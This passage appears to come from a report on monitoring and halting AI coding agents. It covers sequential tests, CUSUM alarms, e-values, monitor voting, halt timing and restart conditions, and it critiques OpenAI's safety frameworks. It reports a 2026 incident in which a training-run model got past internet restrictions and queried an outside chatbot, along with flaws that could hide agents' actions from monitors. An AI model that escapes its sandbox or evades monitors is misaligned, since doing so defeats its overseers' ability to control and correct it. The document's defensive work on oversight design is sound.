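| 10 | 19.4% |
| 20 | 24.8% |
| 100 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% |

Ten tests, each on fresh data, would give a false alarm 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The figure here is lower because the tenth test reuses the data from the first nine, so its result is usually similar to theirs. For yes-or-no outcomes tested one at a time, the chance of a false alarm grows even more slowly, reaching 5.5% after ten tests and 22.7% after 100. With enough tests, though, a false alarm is practically certain.

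One way to limit false alarms from repeated testing is to make each test stricter. McPherson showed in 1974 that running ten tests at the 1.07% significance level keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

### Planned reviews

Medical researchers have developed this remedy furthest, because the board that oversees a drug trial has to look at the results before the trial ends. They plan their looks in advance and choose limits that keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. Statisticians call this a group-sequential design. For the agent, the test at each look could use:

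z = (violations found − violations expected) / √(violations expected)

The expected number is the limit multiplied by the number of tasks so far. A single 5% test would raise an alarm at a z of 1.96. For five equally spaced looks, DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give two sets of stricter limits. Pocock's method uses 2.41 every time. O'Brien and Fleming's uses 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k, so it starts very strict and relaxes. If the laboratory reviews the agent after every 10,000 tasks, the limits are:

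| Review | Violations expected at 1 in 1,000 | Alarm under Pocock | Alarm under O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 31 | 35 |
| 3 | 30 | 44 | 45 |
| 4 | 40 | 56 | 55 |
| 5 | 50 | 68 | 65 |

These counts are approximate because violations this rare do not quite follow a normal distribution. The 5% covers errors in both directions, so the chance of wrongly concluding that the agent has become worse is closer to 2.5%.

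If the agent's rate is 3 in 1,000 from the start, staff can expect about 30 violations by the first review, well over both limits. If the rate rises later, the rise takes longer to detect. The O'Brien–Fleming limit is always about 14.4 violations more than expected, and an agent at 3 in 1,000 adds 2 excess violations per 1,000 tasks, so it takes about 7,200 tasks to reach the limit. The next review may be another 10,000 tasks away. At 50,000 tasks a year, the alarm could come four months after the rise.

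Reviews rarely happen exactly on schedule. Lan and DeMets therefore proposed fixing a spending function, which states how much of the 5% researchers may use up by the time they have a share t of the planned data:

Pocock type: 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Halfway through, the Pocock type has spent 3.1% and the O'Brien–Fleming type only 0.6%. The O'Brien–Fleming type suits a drug trial that should not announce success on weak early evidence. A laboratory looking for harm has more reason to spend early. DeMets and Lan describe a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeat that used a function less strict at the start than O'Brien–Fleming. The trial stopped with less than 10% of the expected events because the drugs were unexpectedly harming patients.

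With a spending function, staff can change the number and dates of the reviews, but they should not choose a date because the latest results look bad. An engineer who calls an extra review after a worrying day breaks this rule, even if they mean well. DeMets and Lan report that someone who deliberately abused the freedom to change the schedule could double the false-alarm rate, though the rate rises much less with the common functions.

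### Adding up small excesses

Planned reviews suit a trial with a fixed end. When the agent is in use indefinitely and could change at any time, the laboratory needs a rule that gives little weight to last year's good behaviour. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, does this by keeping a score that can never fall below zero. In the version for rare events, staff update the score only when a violation occurs:

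new score = max(0, old score + k − tasks since the previous violation)

Violations close together raise the score, and a long gap lowers it. The alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold, h. Staff choose k from an acceptable violation rate, here 1 in 1,000 tasks, and a rate they want to catch quickly, here 3 in 1,000. The usual formula gives k = ln(3) / (0.003 − 0.001) ≈ 549 tasks. Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*, found that slightly higher values of k work better when the rate can change at any moment. Bourke's tables give k = 605 and h = 1,991 for this case.

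With those settings, an agent whose violation rate stays at 1 in 1,000 tasks sets off a false alarm about once every 100 violations, which is 100,000 tasks or two years of use. If the rate rises to 3 in 1,000, the alarm goes off after 7.9 violations on average, which is about 2,600 tasks or 13 working days.

Here is one run with invented gaps, in which the rate rises just after the third violation:

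| Violation | Tasks since the previous one | Change (605 − tasks) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,240 | −635 | 0 |
| 2 | 380 | +225 | 225 |
| 3 | 1,510 | −905 | 0 |
| 4 | 520 | +85 | 85 |
| 5 | 190 | +415 | 500 |
| 6 | 410 | +195 | 695 |
| 7 | 60 | +545 | 1,240 |
| 8 | 700 | −95 | 1,145 |
| 9 | 250 | +355 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 310 | +295 | 1,795 |
| 11 | 180 | +425 | 2,220 (alarm) |

No single gap between violations after the rise would have proved much. The agent even went 700 tasks without a violation, which barely lowered the score. The alarm went off after eight violations in 2,620 tasks.

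*A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM Control*, by Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues, explains that an equivalent chart can update after every task, adding a point for each violation and subtracting a small constant each time. Reynolds and Stoumbos showed in 1999 that such a chart detects a change substantially faster than testing the items in batches. The chemical company DuPont has run more than 100,000 CUSUMs a day, according to Saccucci and colleagues. It almost always started them at half the alarm line instead of zero, so that a chart signals sooner if a repair has not worked. Bourke's false-alarm figure already includes this head start.

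The figures also assume that violations occur independently, but an agent's violations may not. One project with badly set permissions could produce six violations in an afternoon. Bourke tested the same chart on more clustered events and found that, in the most clustered case, false alarms came every 15 violations instead of every 100. The laboratory would then have a false alarm every three or four months. It could count violations with the same cause as one incident, if it decides what counts as the same cause before the alarm goes off.

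### Betting against the agent

An engineer may want to check the evidence at an unplanned moment, perhaps because a colleague has just reported something odd. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) uses gambling to explain tests that stay valid no matter how often, or why, someone checks the results.

Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that the agent's violation rate is higher than p₀ = 1 in 1,000. The sceptic guesses that the real rate is r = 3 in 1,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives the formula for yes-or-no safety results. After each task, the sceptic's money changes as follows:

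violation: multiply by r / p₀ = 0.003 / 0.001 = 3

no violation: multiply by (1 − r) / (1 − p₀) = 0.997 / 0.999 ≈ 0.998

If the agent's rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × (0.997 / 0.999) = 1, so the bet is fair. The sceptic's chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If more than 1 in 20 of a large group of sceptics reached $20 and stopped there, the group would average more than the $1 each started with, which is impossible in a fair game.

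The sceptic's money is an e-value, a measure of evidence against the starting assumption. If the alarm is set to go off at $20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%, even if staff check after every task for years. Setting it at $100 lowers that limit to 1%.

In the earlier run, a sceptic who started betting when the rate rose would have had about $17 after seven violations and $35 after eight, so the alarm would have gone off at the same violation as the CUSUM's. But a sceptic who started betting at the run's first task would have had 5 cents left when the rate rose, and less than $2 at the end of the run. On average, a rise to 3 in 1,000 takes about 2,600 tasks to detect if the betting starts when the rate rises, and about 9,600 if it starts 10,000 tasks earlier.

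Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by topping the sceptic's money back up to $1 whenever it falls below that:

new money = multiplier × max(old money, $1)

Taking logarithms turns this into a CUSUM. With the free top-ups, a false alarm will eventually happen, so the rule now limits how often false alarms occur. If the alarm line is 1/α, they come at least 1/α observations apart on average. The laboratory can treat each violation, together with the gap before it, as one observation. Setting the line at $100 then guarantees an average of at least 100 violations between false alarms. With that line, the alarm takes roughly 3,700 tasks to detect the rise, compared with 2,600 under Bourke's settings.

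The longer wait gives the laboratory a guarantee that holds even when violations are not independent, as long as the chance of a violation, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 1 in 1,000. That condition can fail even if the yearly average is within the limit. If server maintenance is riskier than programming and comes in week-long runs, the chance will exceed the limit during those weeks.

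The sceptic also had to guess r. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* spreads the starting money evenly over many possible rates, so some of it is on a rate close to the true one. The rest is largely wasted, which slows the alarm.

| | Planned reviews | CUSUM | A single bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule limits | Chance of a false alarm by the last review | How often false alarms come | Chance of ever having a false alarm |
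| Tasks needed to notice a rise to 3 in 1,000 | Up to about 17,000 | About 2,600 | 2,600 to 9,600 or more, depending on when the bet starts |
| Best use | A trial with a fixed end | Watching for a change at an unknown time | Checking a claim at unplanned moments |

Under the laboratory's earlier assumptions, a violation does $1,000 of damage on average (5% × 2% × $1 million). An agent with a violation rate of 3 in 1,000 would do about $8,000 of damage before the CUSUM alarm, and up to about $52,000 before a planned review caught it. These rules don't apply to the near-zero caps, where one confirmed case is enough.

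### Alarms for language models in use

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that deployed models need these alarms as well as tests before release. Users adapt to earlier answers, and developers update the model and its tools, so one interaction can affect the next. Xie proposes scoring each interaction for a property such as safety and raising an alarm when a statistic calculated from the scores crosses a threshold.

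*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses a similar method for companies that run openly available models for others. Its software accepts a company for a type of task once the company's answers are accurate enough, then uses a CUSUM to detect any later decline. The acceptance test works as a gate that keeps out unchecked companies, and the CUSUM works as an alarm for those already accepted. The paper also shows that the delay grows with the inverse square of the drop in accuracy, so a drop half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

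A CUSUM can also work within a single answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point where a model starts to make things up. Its detector took an average of 11 to 13 tokens to catch this, compared with 31 for a simpler method with the same false-alarm rate. But the detector's average covers only the cases it caught. A reviewer comparing two alarms should ask for the share of cases missed as well as the delay, because an alarm can look fast by missing the difficult cases.

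Using another language model to check every step an agent takes requires a lot of compute. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) therefore runs CUSUMs (cumulative-sum tests), which need little compute, on several signals from the agent and uses the language model only for cases that need a closer look.

An alarm can also go off when something other than the agent's behavior has changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that harmless changes should not trigger costly interventions. If the laboratory's engineers switch to another programming language, an alarm that tracks the kind of work will go off even if the agent behaves as well as before. An alarm that counts violations avoids this, but it will go off if a better monitor starts finding violations that the old one missed. When the laboratory replaces its monitor, it should run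 the old and new monitors together for a while and reset the acceptable violation rate to match the new monitor's count.

### When any alarm can halt the agent

Suppose the laboratory has ten independent monitors, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, and any one of them can halt the agent. The chance of a spurious halt is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% a day

False alarms would stop the agent on about 24 of the 250 working days in a year. Engineers would soon want to disconnect the monitors, or would restart the agent without investigating.

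Any one alarm can stop the agent, so the Bonferroni correction is appropriate here, although the gate did not need it. Limiting each of the ten monitors to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day keeps the total at or below 1% a day.

Stricter alarms are slower, but with a CUSUM the added delay is modest. In Bourke's tables, reducing false alarms from one per 100 violations to one per 1,000 raises the average delay in detecting the threefold rise from 7.9 violations to 12.8. The laboratory could therefore run ten of the stricter charts with no more false alarms in total than one chart gave before, and wait about 60% longer to detect that rise.

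### Letting several monitors vote

If several monitors watch for the same hazard, the laboratory can require some of them to agree before it halts the agent. For n independent monitors that each raise an alarm with probability p, the chance that at least r do so is:

P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = r to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j monitors from n. Take four monitors that each have a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real violation:

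| Alarms needed to halt | Spurious halt | Real violation detected |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 4 | 3.9% | 99.99% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.06% | 99.6% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.0004% | 94.8% |
| All 4 | 0.000001% | 65.6% |

Halting only when at least two of the four monitors raise an alarm makes false halts more than 60 times rarer than halting on any single alarm, and it barely reduces detection. Requiring all four alarms misses a third of real violations, which is more than one monitor would miss alone.

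Two-out-of-four voting is common in nuclear power. Four separate channels monitor the same quantity, such as the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, and the reactor shuts down if two of them measure a dangerous value. This way, one faulty sensor can't shut down the plant or prevent a shutdown by itself.

Nuclear plants also have to decide what happens to the vote while a channel is out of service. Curtiss-Wright's *RPS Test Box Fact Sheet* (2023) describes two options. Some plants count the channel under test as an alarm, so one more is enough for a shutdown. Many now leave it out, so that two of the other three must agree. With the monitors above, the options compare like this:

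| Fourth monitor | Rule for the other three | Spurious halt | Real violation detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as an alarm | 1 of 3 | 3.0% | 99.9% |
| Left out | 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 97.2% |

The laboratory also needs a rule for when a monitor is offline, because monitors crash and need updates. Counting a missing monitor as an alarm is safer and matches how the gate treats missing results, but a long outage would cause many spurious halts. The laboratory might count it as an alarm by default and let staff exclude it for a few hours during planned maintenance. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, for two planned reactors in Texas, requires a person to turn a key-operated switch to bypass a channel. A laboratory could similarly require a named person to approve each bypass.

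Voting works badly when each monitor watches for a different hazard. Suppose one monitor looks for unauthorized access, and the other three look for misreporting, planted instructions and data leaks. If the agent starts breaking into systems and does nothing else wrong, the first monitor has a 90% chance of noticing, and each of the others has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. Under a two-of-four rule, the laboratory would halt the agent only about 2.7% of the time.

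Reactors avoid this by voting on each quantity separately. Two pressure channels can shut down the reactor even if every neutron channel is normal. The laboratory can do the same by giving each of its five hazards four monitors and halting the agent when at least two monitors for the same hazard raise an alarm. With the rates above, the agent would be halted needlessly on 0.3% of days, or about once a year. If any of the 20 monitors could halt the agent alone, that would happen on 18% of days.

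### When the monitors share a fault

All these figures assume the monitors make mistakes independently. Koshy, an engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a plant where a single voltage spike knocked out two of four backup power supplies. The other two had the same weakness and survived by luck. Losing all four could have blacked out the plant's onsite control system.

Software makes this problem worse. A report for the NRC explains that engineers of older analog systems could usually assume that faults common to several channels would develop slowly, through corrosion or wear. Identical software, however, can fail in every channel at once.

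Monitors built from language models are especially likely to share faults. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that language models' errors are correlated and that models used as judges are unreliable. Four copies of one model given the same instructions and records are little better than one monitor, whatever the voting rule.

As with the gate's tests, even a small shared fault can cause most of the errors. If 5% of violations leave no trace in the records that all four monitors read, the two-of-four rule misses 5.4% of violations instead of 0.4%. If a bad software update made every monitor raise an alarm on the same 0.5% of days, spurious halts would become more than nine times as common, and even requiring all four monitors to agree would not prevent the extra halts.

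The laboratory can reduce the risk by making the monitors different. One might read the agent's reasoning, another its commands, a third the network logs and a fourth the record of files it opened. The laboratory can check how independent the monitors are by staging 1,000 violations. If each monitor misses 10% of them independently, the two-of-four rule should miss about 4. If the rule misses 50, the monitors tend to miss the same violations, and staff can look for what those 50 have in common.

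## Halting and restarting

An alarm rule determines when to warn the staff, but the agent keeps working until a halt takes effect. The time from a violation to that moment has four parts:

total time = detection + acknowledgement + decision + enforcement

Halting an agent takes four steps. Detection lasts until the monitor raises an alert, and acknowledgement lasts until someone takes up the alert. The decision ends with an order to halt or a finding that the alert was false. Enforcement ends when the agent can take no further action. A halt prevents a harm only if the four steps together take less time than the harm does, so speeding up three of them achieves little while the fourth is slow.

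### A stop that took two and a half hours

On Sunday, September 20, 2026, a model in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the restrictions that should have kept it off the live internet. It reached an outside chatbot and, once it knew the connection worked, sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from its task and four asked for ways to reach more of the web, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Together with CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, that account gives the timing of the response:

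| Time since the agent's request | Event | Step completed |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 minutes | The monitor raises an alert | Detection |
| About 15 minutes | A person takes up the alert | Acknowledgement |
| About 2 hours 45 minutes | Staff stop the run by hand | Decision and enforcement |

The first two steps went well, even on a Sunday, but the last two took about 150 of the 165 minutes. An instant alert would have cut the total only to 153 minutes, while stopping the run within ten minutes of staff taking up the alert would have cut it to 25 minutes.

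OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. It did not, and OpenAI says this caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Staff may have assumed that, since the run had not stopped, the alert did not require a halt. If so, they responded more slowly than they would have under a purely manual procedure, because they waited for the automatic stop.

The safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. After stopping the run, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools. It restarted on October 1, 11 days after the incident. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face break-in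 had proved insufficient.

### How Control Room stops a job

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models in its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a service that covers training, evaluation and data processing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training run. The job registers with Control Room and gets an identifier tied to an approved safety case.
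2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to an inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, and only then produces the output.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. The engine refuses the job's next request, and the model produces nothing more for it.

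The refusal applies to every model and every engine the job uses. It takes effect within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the order. The delay comes from a cache of recent permissions, which saves the engines from sending every check to the central service. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI put the check in the engines because many teams write the code for research jobs and change it often. If each job had to carry out its own shutdown, a programming error could make a job impossible to stop. The inference software has far fewer versions, and every request passes through it. The company also searches continuously for engines started without the check, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

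If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse all requests until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. A gate that treats a missing result as a failure follows the same principle. This prevents anyone from keeping a job running by disabling the service, but it also means that an outage stops all research that needs a model. If the service worked 99.9% of the time, that research would stop for nearly nine hours a year.

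Control Room handles only enforcement. It does not detect violations or prevent a model from attempting them, and the 35 seconds start when the order arrives, so they exclude the time spent deciding whether to send it. It would not have resolved the staff's confusion on September 20. But if the monitor had sent the order itself when it raised the alert, the run would have ended within 13 minutes. OpenAI now lets its monitors do this for sufficiently serious problems, and this change would account for most of the time saved.

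Cutting a job off from the model doesn't stop the job's own code, so a command that the agent has already started, such as a long upload, might continue. The invented laboratory should therefore cut the agent's network connection at the same time.

Control Room covers research only. OpenAI says it can already take models offline quickly in the separate infrastructure that serves customers, but it does not say how long this takes. It has not published an independent test of Control Room, and CIOL notes that the company has not said how often the system has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were mistakes. Without those figures, outsiders can judge the design but not how well it works in practice.

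### Time allowances for the coding agent

The laboratory's 60-second limit is half the time the agent would need to copy the main code repository, but it covers only enforcement. To protect the repository, all four steps have to finish within those 60 seconds.

Other harms take longer. Suppose staff estimate that an agent which logs in to a server with a stray password would need an hour to do serious damage there. Allowing half that time again leaves a twofold margin:

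| Step | Copying the repository | Misusing a password |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Acknowledgement | None, because software responds | 5 minutes |
| Decision | 5 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Enforcement | 35 seconds | 1 minute |
| **Total** | **60 seconds** | **30 minutes** |

If enforcement takes as long as OpenAI's, the left-hand column leaves only 25 seconds for everything else. No one can read and judge an alert in that time, so the laboratory needs an automatic halt or the hold on large uploads suggested earlier. In the right-hand column, a person has enough time to respond if they are on duty. If nobody answers alerts at night, the laboratory can take the agent offline when the last engineer goes home.

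The condition for passing the gate should apply to the total time from the violation to the halt. The damage depends only on how long the agent keeps going, so a quick decision can make up for slow detection here. Separate time allowances for each step are still useful for finding which one to improve. In each drill, staff should start the clock when they stage the violation, without warning the people on duty. A drill that began with the order to halt would have missed the whole problem of September 20.

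### Automatic halts, human halts and timers

An automatic halt is fast, works at any hour and does not require anyone to feel confident enough to stop the agent. A person is slower but may have information the monitor lacks, for example that a supplier agreed that morning to give the agent access. Which is better depends on how often alerts are false and how much damage the agent can do while a person decides.

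Suppose a spurious halt costs the laboratory $2,000 in lost work. Under its earlier assumptions, a violation that nobody stops does $20,000 of damage on average, a 2% chance of losing $1 million. If q is the probability that an alert is real, and waiting for a person would mean stopping the agent too late, an automatic halt is worthwhile when:

q × $20,000 > (1 − q) × $2,000

This holds when q is above 1 in 11, so the laboratory could accept almost ten false alerts for every real one. If a person would usually act soon enough to prevent half the damage, halting at once saves only $10,000 per real violation, and the break-even point rises to 1 in 6. Waiting would usually be cheaper for a violation that staff could easily reverse the next day.

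A timer combines the two approaches: it gives people a chance to respond and halts the agent if they don't. In its September 2026 training guidelines, OpenAI proposed that a run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This helps when an alert arrives while everyone is asleep. It would not have stopped the run on September 20, because a person acknowledged that alert after three minutes.

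According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An unresolved alert is therefore enough for a halt, without proof that the model did something dangerous.

OpenAI published this rule a month before the September incident. If the monitor gave that alert the highest priority, the rule required a pause about two hours before staff stopped the run. But people had to apply the rule, and people who are unsure whether a halt is needed may also be unsure whether the rule applies.

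The laboratory can avoid this by letting software enforce the deadline. For password misuse, staff have 19 minutes in total to acknowledge the alert and make a decision. The software should start a timer when the alert is raised and halt the agent when the time runs out, unless a named person has recorded why the alert is false. Opening the alert should not stop the timer.

### The pressure to silence alarms

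The $2,000 estimate leaves out how people react to repeated interruptions. If any one of the laboratory's 20 monitors could halt the agent, spurious halts would occur on about 45 working days a year and cost $90,000. That is nearly as much as the $100,000 a year in damage from unauthorized actions that the laboratory will tolerate, and managers would reasonably ask whether the monitors were worth having.

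Staff may also start muting monitors. A monitor that catches 95% of violations but is off for a fifth of the agent's tasks catches only 76% overall, assuming violations are equally common throughout. The real figure could be lower, because engineers are most likely to mute a monitor when they are busy, and the agent may be doing its hardest work then. A less sensitive monitor that catches 90% and stays on would protect the laboratory better.

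Smaller halts also reduce the pressure. When OpenAI restored limited access to its long-running model in July 2026, it added a monitor that can pause a single session and alert the user, who can continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The replay covered only a small set of situations, so it provides little evidence about rare failures.

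A false alarm then delays one user by a few minutes. But that user may dismiss a real alert to meet a deadline. The invented laboratory could let users dismiss minor alerts and require someone outside the project to clear serious ones. Muting a monitor should need the same approval as loosening a limit, and should end automatically after a few hours.

IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants the senior people in charge of a training run to be accountable for the response to incidents, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to prepare for a halt, but it could also give them a reason to avoid one if the reviews count every halt as a failure. The reviews should instead consider how quickly the team responded and whether it found the cause.

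The agent must not be able to alter or evade its alarms. In October 2026, outside reviewers reported a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### What should happen before a restart

Bostrom's warning about impatient managers who switch the system back on applies most strongly after a halt, when work has stopped and everyone knows what is being lost to the delay. The laboratory should therefore write its restart conditions in advance. Staff must find the cause, test the fix and rerun every measure that the fault or the fix could have affected. The agent should also have to meet a stricter limit to regain access than to keep it.

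OpenAI set two conditions for ending its September pause. It had to confirm that it had closed the original gap, and it had to attack the rest of the system to look for others. Through these attacks, it found the escape routes described earlier, which would still have been open at the restart if it had repaired only the original gap. OpenAI fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

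The company also said that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A more difficult route could still exist, and a search of this kind may be unable to rule one out. That is a good reason to keep searching after the restart, as OpenAI does.

Fixes need to be checked by someone other than the people who made them. When METR and Redwood Research published their findings in October, they had not verified OpenAI's patches for the flaws they had found.

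OpenAI did not resume training the model that got out, even though the training had already correctly penalized this behaviour. The penalty had evidently not prevented it, so continuing with the same penalty would have been hard to defend as a fix. The invented laboratory should set a deadline of, say, a month for finding the cause of a violation, and likewise retire that version of the agent if staff cannot explain the violation by then.

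### Restarting the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent finds a supplier's password in an old settings file and uses it to log in to the supplier's server. The monitor raises an alert after eight minutes. An engineer responds four minutes later and tries to find out whether the supplier had agreed to the login. Nobody answers before the timer runs out, so the agent loses its access 28 minutes after the violation.

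If the supplier then confirms in writing that it had given permission, the alert was false and the agent can go back online at once. The laboratory should insist on positive evidence like this, because a search that finds nothing wrong is not enough. The FDA also requires positive evidence before a manufacturer may blame a bad result on its own testing laboratory.

If the violation was real, the restart conditions might look like this:

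| Condition | What the laboratory requires |
|---|---|
| Cause found | Staff can reproduce the failure and show that the agent treats any password in its folder as permission to use it |
| Fix tested | A retrained agent completes 119 new tasks, each containing a stray password, without using one |
| Affected measures rerun | The retrained agent passes all five conditions again, because it is a new version |
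| Stricter limit for reopening | Its rate of unauthorized actions is below 1 in 2,000 |

The figure of 119 is based on the earlier assumption that the agent meets a stray password in 1 of 50 tasks and exceeds its authorization only by using one. An overall limit of 1 in 2,000 then becomes 1 in 40 on tasks that contain a password, and 119 clean results are enough to show that the rate is below this limit at the 5% level. If staff had only moved the passwords out of the agent's reach, without changing the agent, they could rerun the authorization test alone.

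The limit for restarting is stricter for two reasons. The agent had already passed the original tests when it broke into the server, so passing them again would prove little. And if the same limit applied to halting and restarting, an agent close to it could repeatedly lose and regain access as its results varied by chance. With a gap between the limits, the agent has to improve clearly before it returns, and chance variation is less likely to halt it again.

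This protection makes the authorization test longer and harder to pass. The test, which allows up to five violations, now needs about 21,000 tasks and takes nearly nine days with 50 running at once. An agent that exceeds its authorization in 2 of 10,000 tasks passes 75% of the time, down from 98% at the original gate. An agent that does so in 4 of 10,000 tasks passes only 16% of the time, although it would have been allowed to stay online if it had never been halted. The laboratory can accept this more easily because, once staff understand the cause, they can let the agent work in the meantime as it did before the gate opened, asking a person each time it needs the internet.

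The laboratory also has to deal with what the agent did before the halt. OpenAI's guidelines recommend making it easy to trace where a misaligned model's output went, such as into training data or the grading of other models, so that developers can remove its effects. In this case, staff should search the old logs for other passwords the agent used, tell the owners of any systems it entered, and review the code it wrote while it had that access.

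Access can then return in steps. After the July break-in, OpenAI examined its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, and later prioritized safety and alignment work when moving workloads to more secure systems. The laboratory might start with two engineers whose projects contain no outside passwords. It should also restart the agent's CUSUM chart halfway to the alarm line, as DuPont does.

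## What published frameworks require and how to judge them

The invented laboratory's staff can look up their own tests, drills and overrides. People outside an AI company can usually see only its published framework, which sets out when the company will hold a model back or strengthen its protections. Writing the framework's rule as a formula helps separate what the company has promised from what it has left to its own judgement.

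### If a model is dangerous enough, then every safeguard

Most frameworks follow one pattern, where → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and":

for every danger: threshold crossed → (safeguard 1 ∧ safeguard 2 ∧ …)

The part in brackets is a conjunctive rule. But the laboratory's five conditions always apply, while these safeguards are required only once the company concludes that its model has crossed the threshold, so a model that the company places below the threshold satisfies the rule without any safeguards.

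Suppose a company overlooks 20% of the models that have crossed a threshold, and its tests wrongly approve inadequate safeguards 5% of the time. A dangerous model with inadequate safeguards then gets through with probability:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24%

Halving the error rate of the safeguard tests would reduce this only to 22%, while halving the share of overlooked models would reduce it to 14.5%. An outside reader should therefore closely examine how the company decides that a model is below a threshold, especially what it does when the tests are inconclusive.

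### OpenAI's two frameworks

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a model with High cyber ability, the rule is:

High → (security controls ∧ safeguards against misuse ∧ safeguards against misalignment)

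OpenAI must have the misuse safeguards in place before it releases the model to outsiders, and the misalignment safeguards before it uses the model internally on a large scale. The rule for biology has only the first two parts, and the rule for AI research has only the security controls.

At the Critical level in any of the three areas, OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this could let development resume once the measures are specified, even if they are not yet in place. But elsewhere the framework requires sufficient safeguards during development.

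The framework's test for sufficient safeguards contains an "or":

for every known route to severe harm, at least one claim holds

For misuse, the claims are that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring catches them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI could therefore justify releasing a model that rarely refuses dangerous requests if it is confident enough in its vetting of users. The word "known" also excludes routes that nobody has thought of.

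OpenAI's framework makes limited use of numbers. Before testing a model, the company sets the scores that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold, but its Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence. OpenAI also plans to set a minimum effectiveness for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't include these minimums. For this reason, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

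The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. That person can decide without the advisory group, which the company's leadership appoints. The board can reverse the decision.

A further clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must meet all four conditions: it has rigorously confirmed the release, finds that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and stays more protective than the other developer. Outsiders can easily check only the public acknowledgement.

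In May 2026 the company added OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage, a far lower bar than the older framework's. The rule is simpler:

release → every remaining risk is acceptable

OpenAI sorts cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks into three tiers each, though it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has no settled tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference. When it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as if it had, which reduces the weakness in the "if" half of the rule. It also records foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. If OpenAI published those conditions for each model, outsiders could use them as tripwires.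 OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

### Anthropic, Google and the European code

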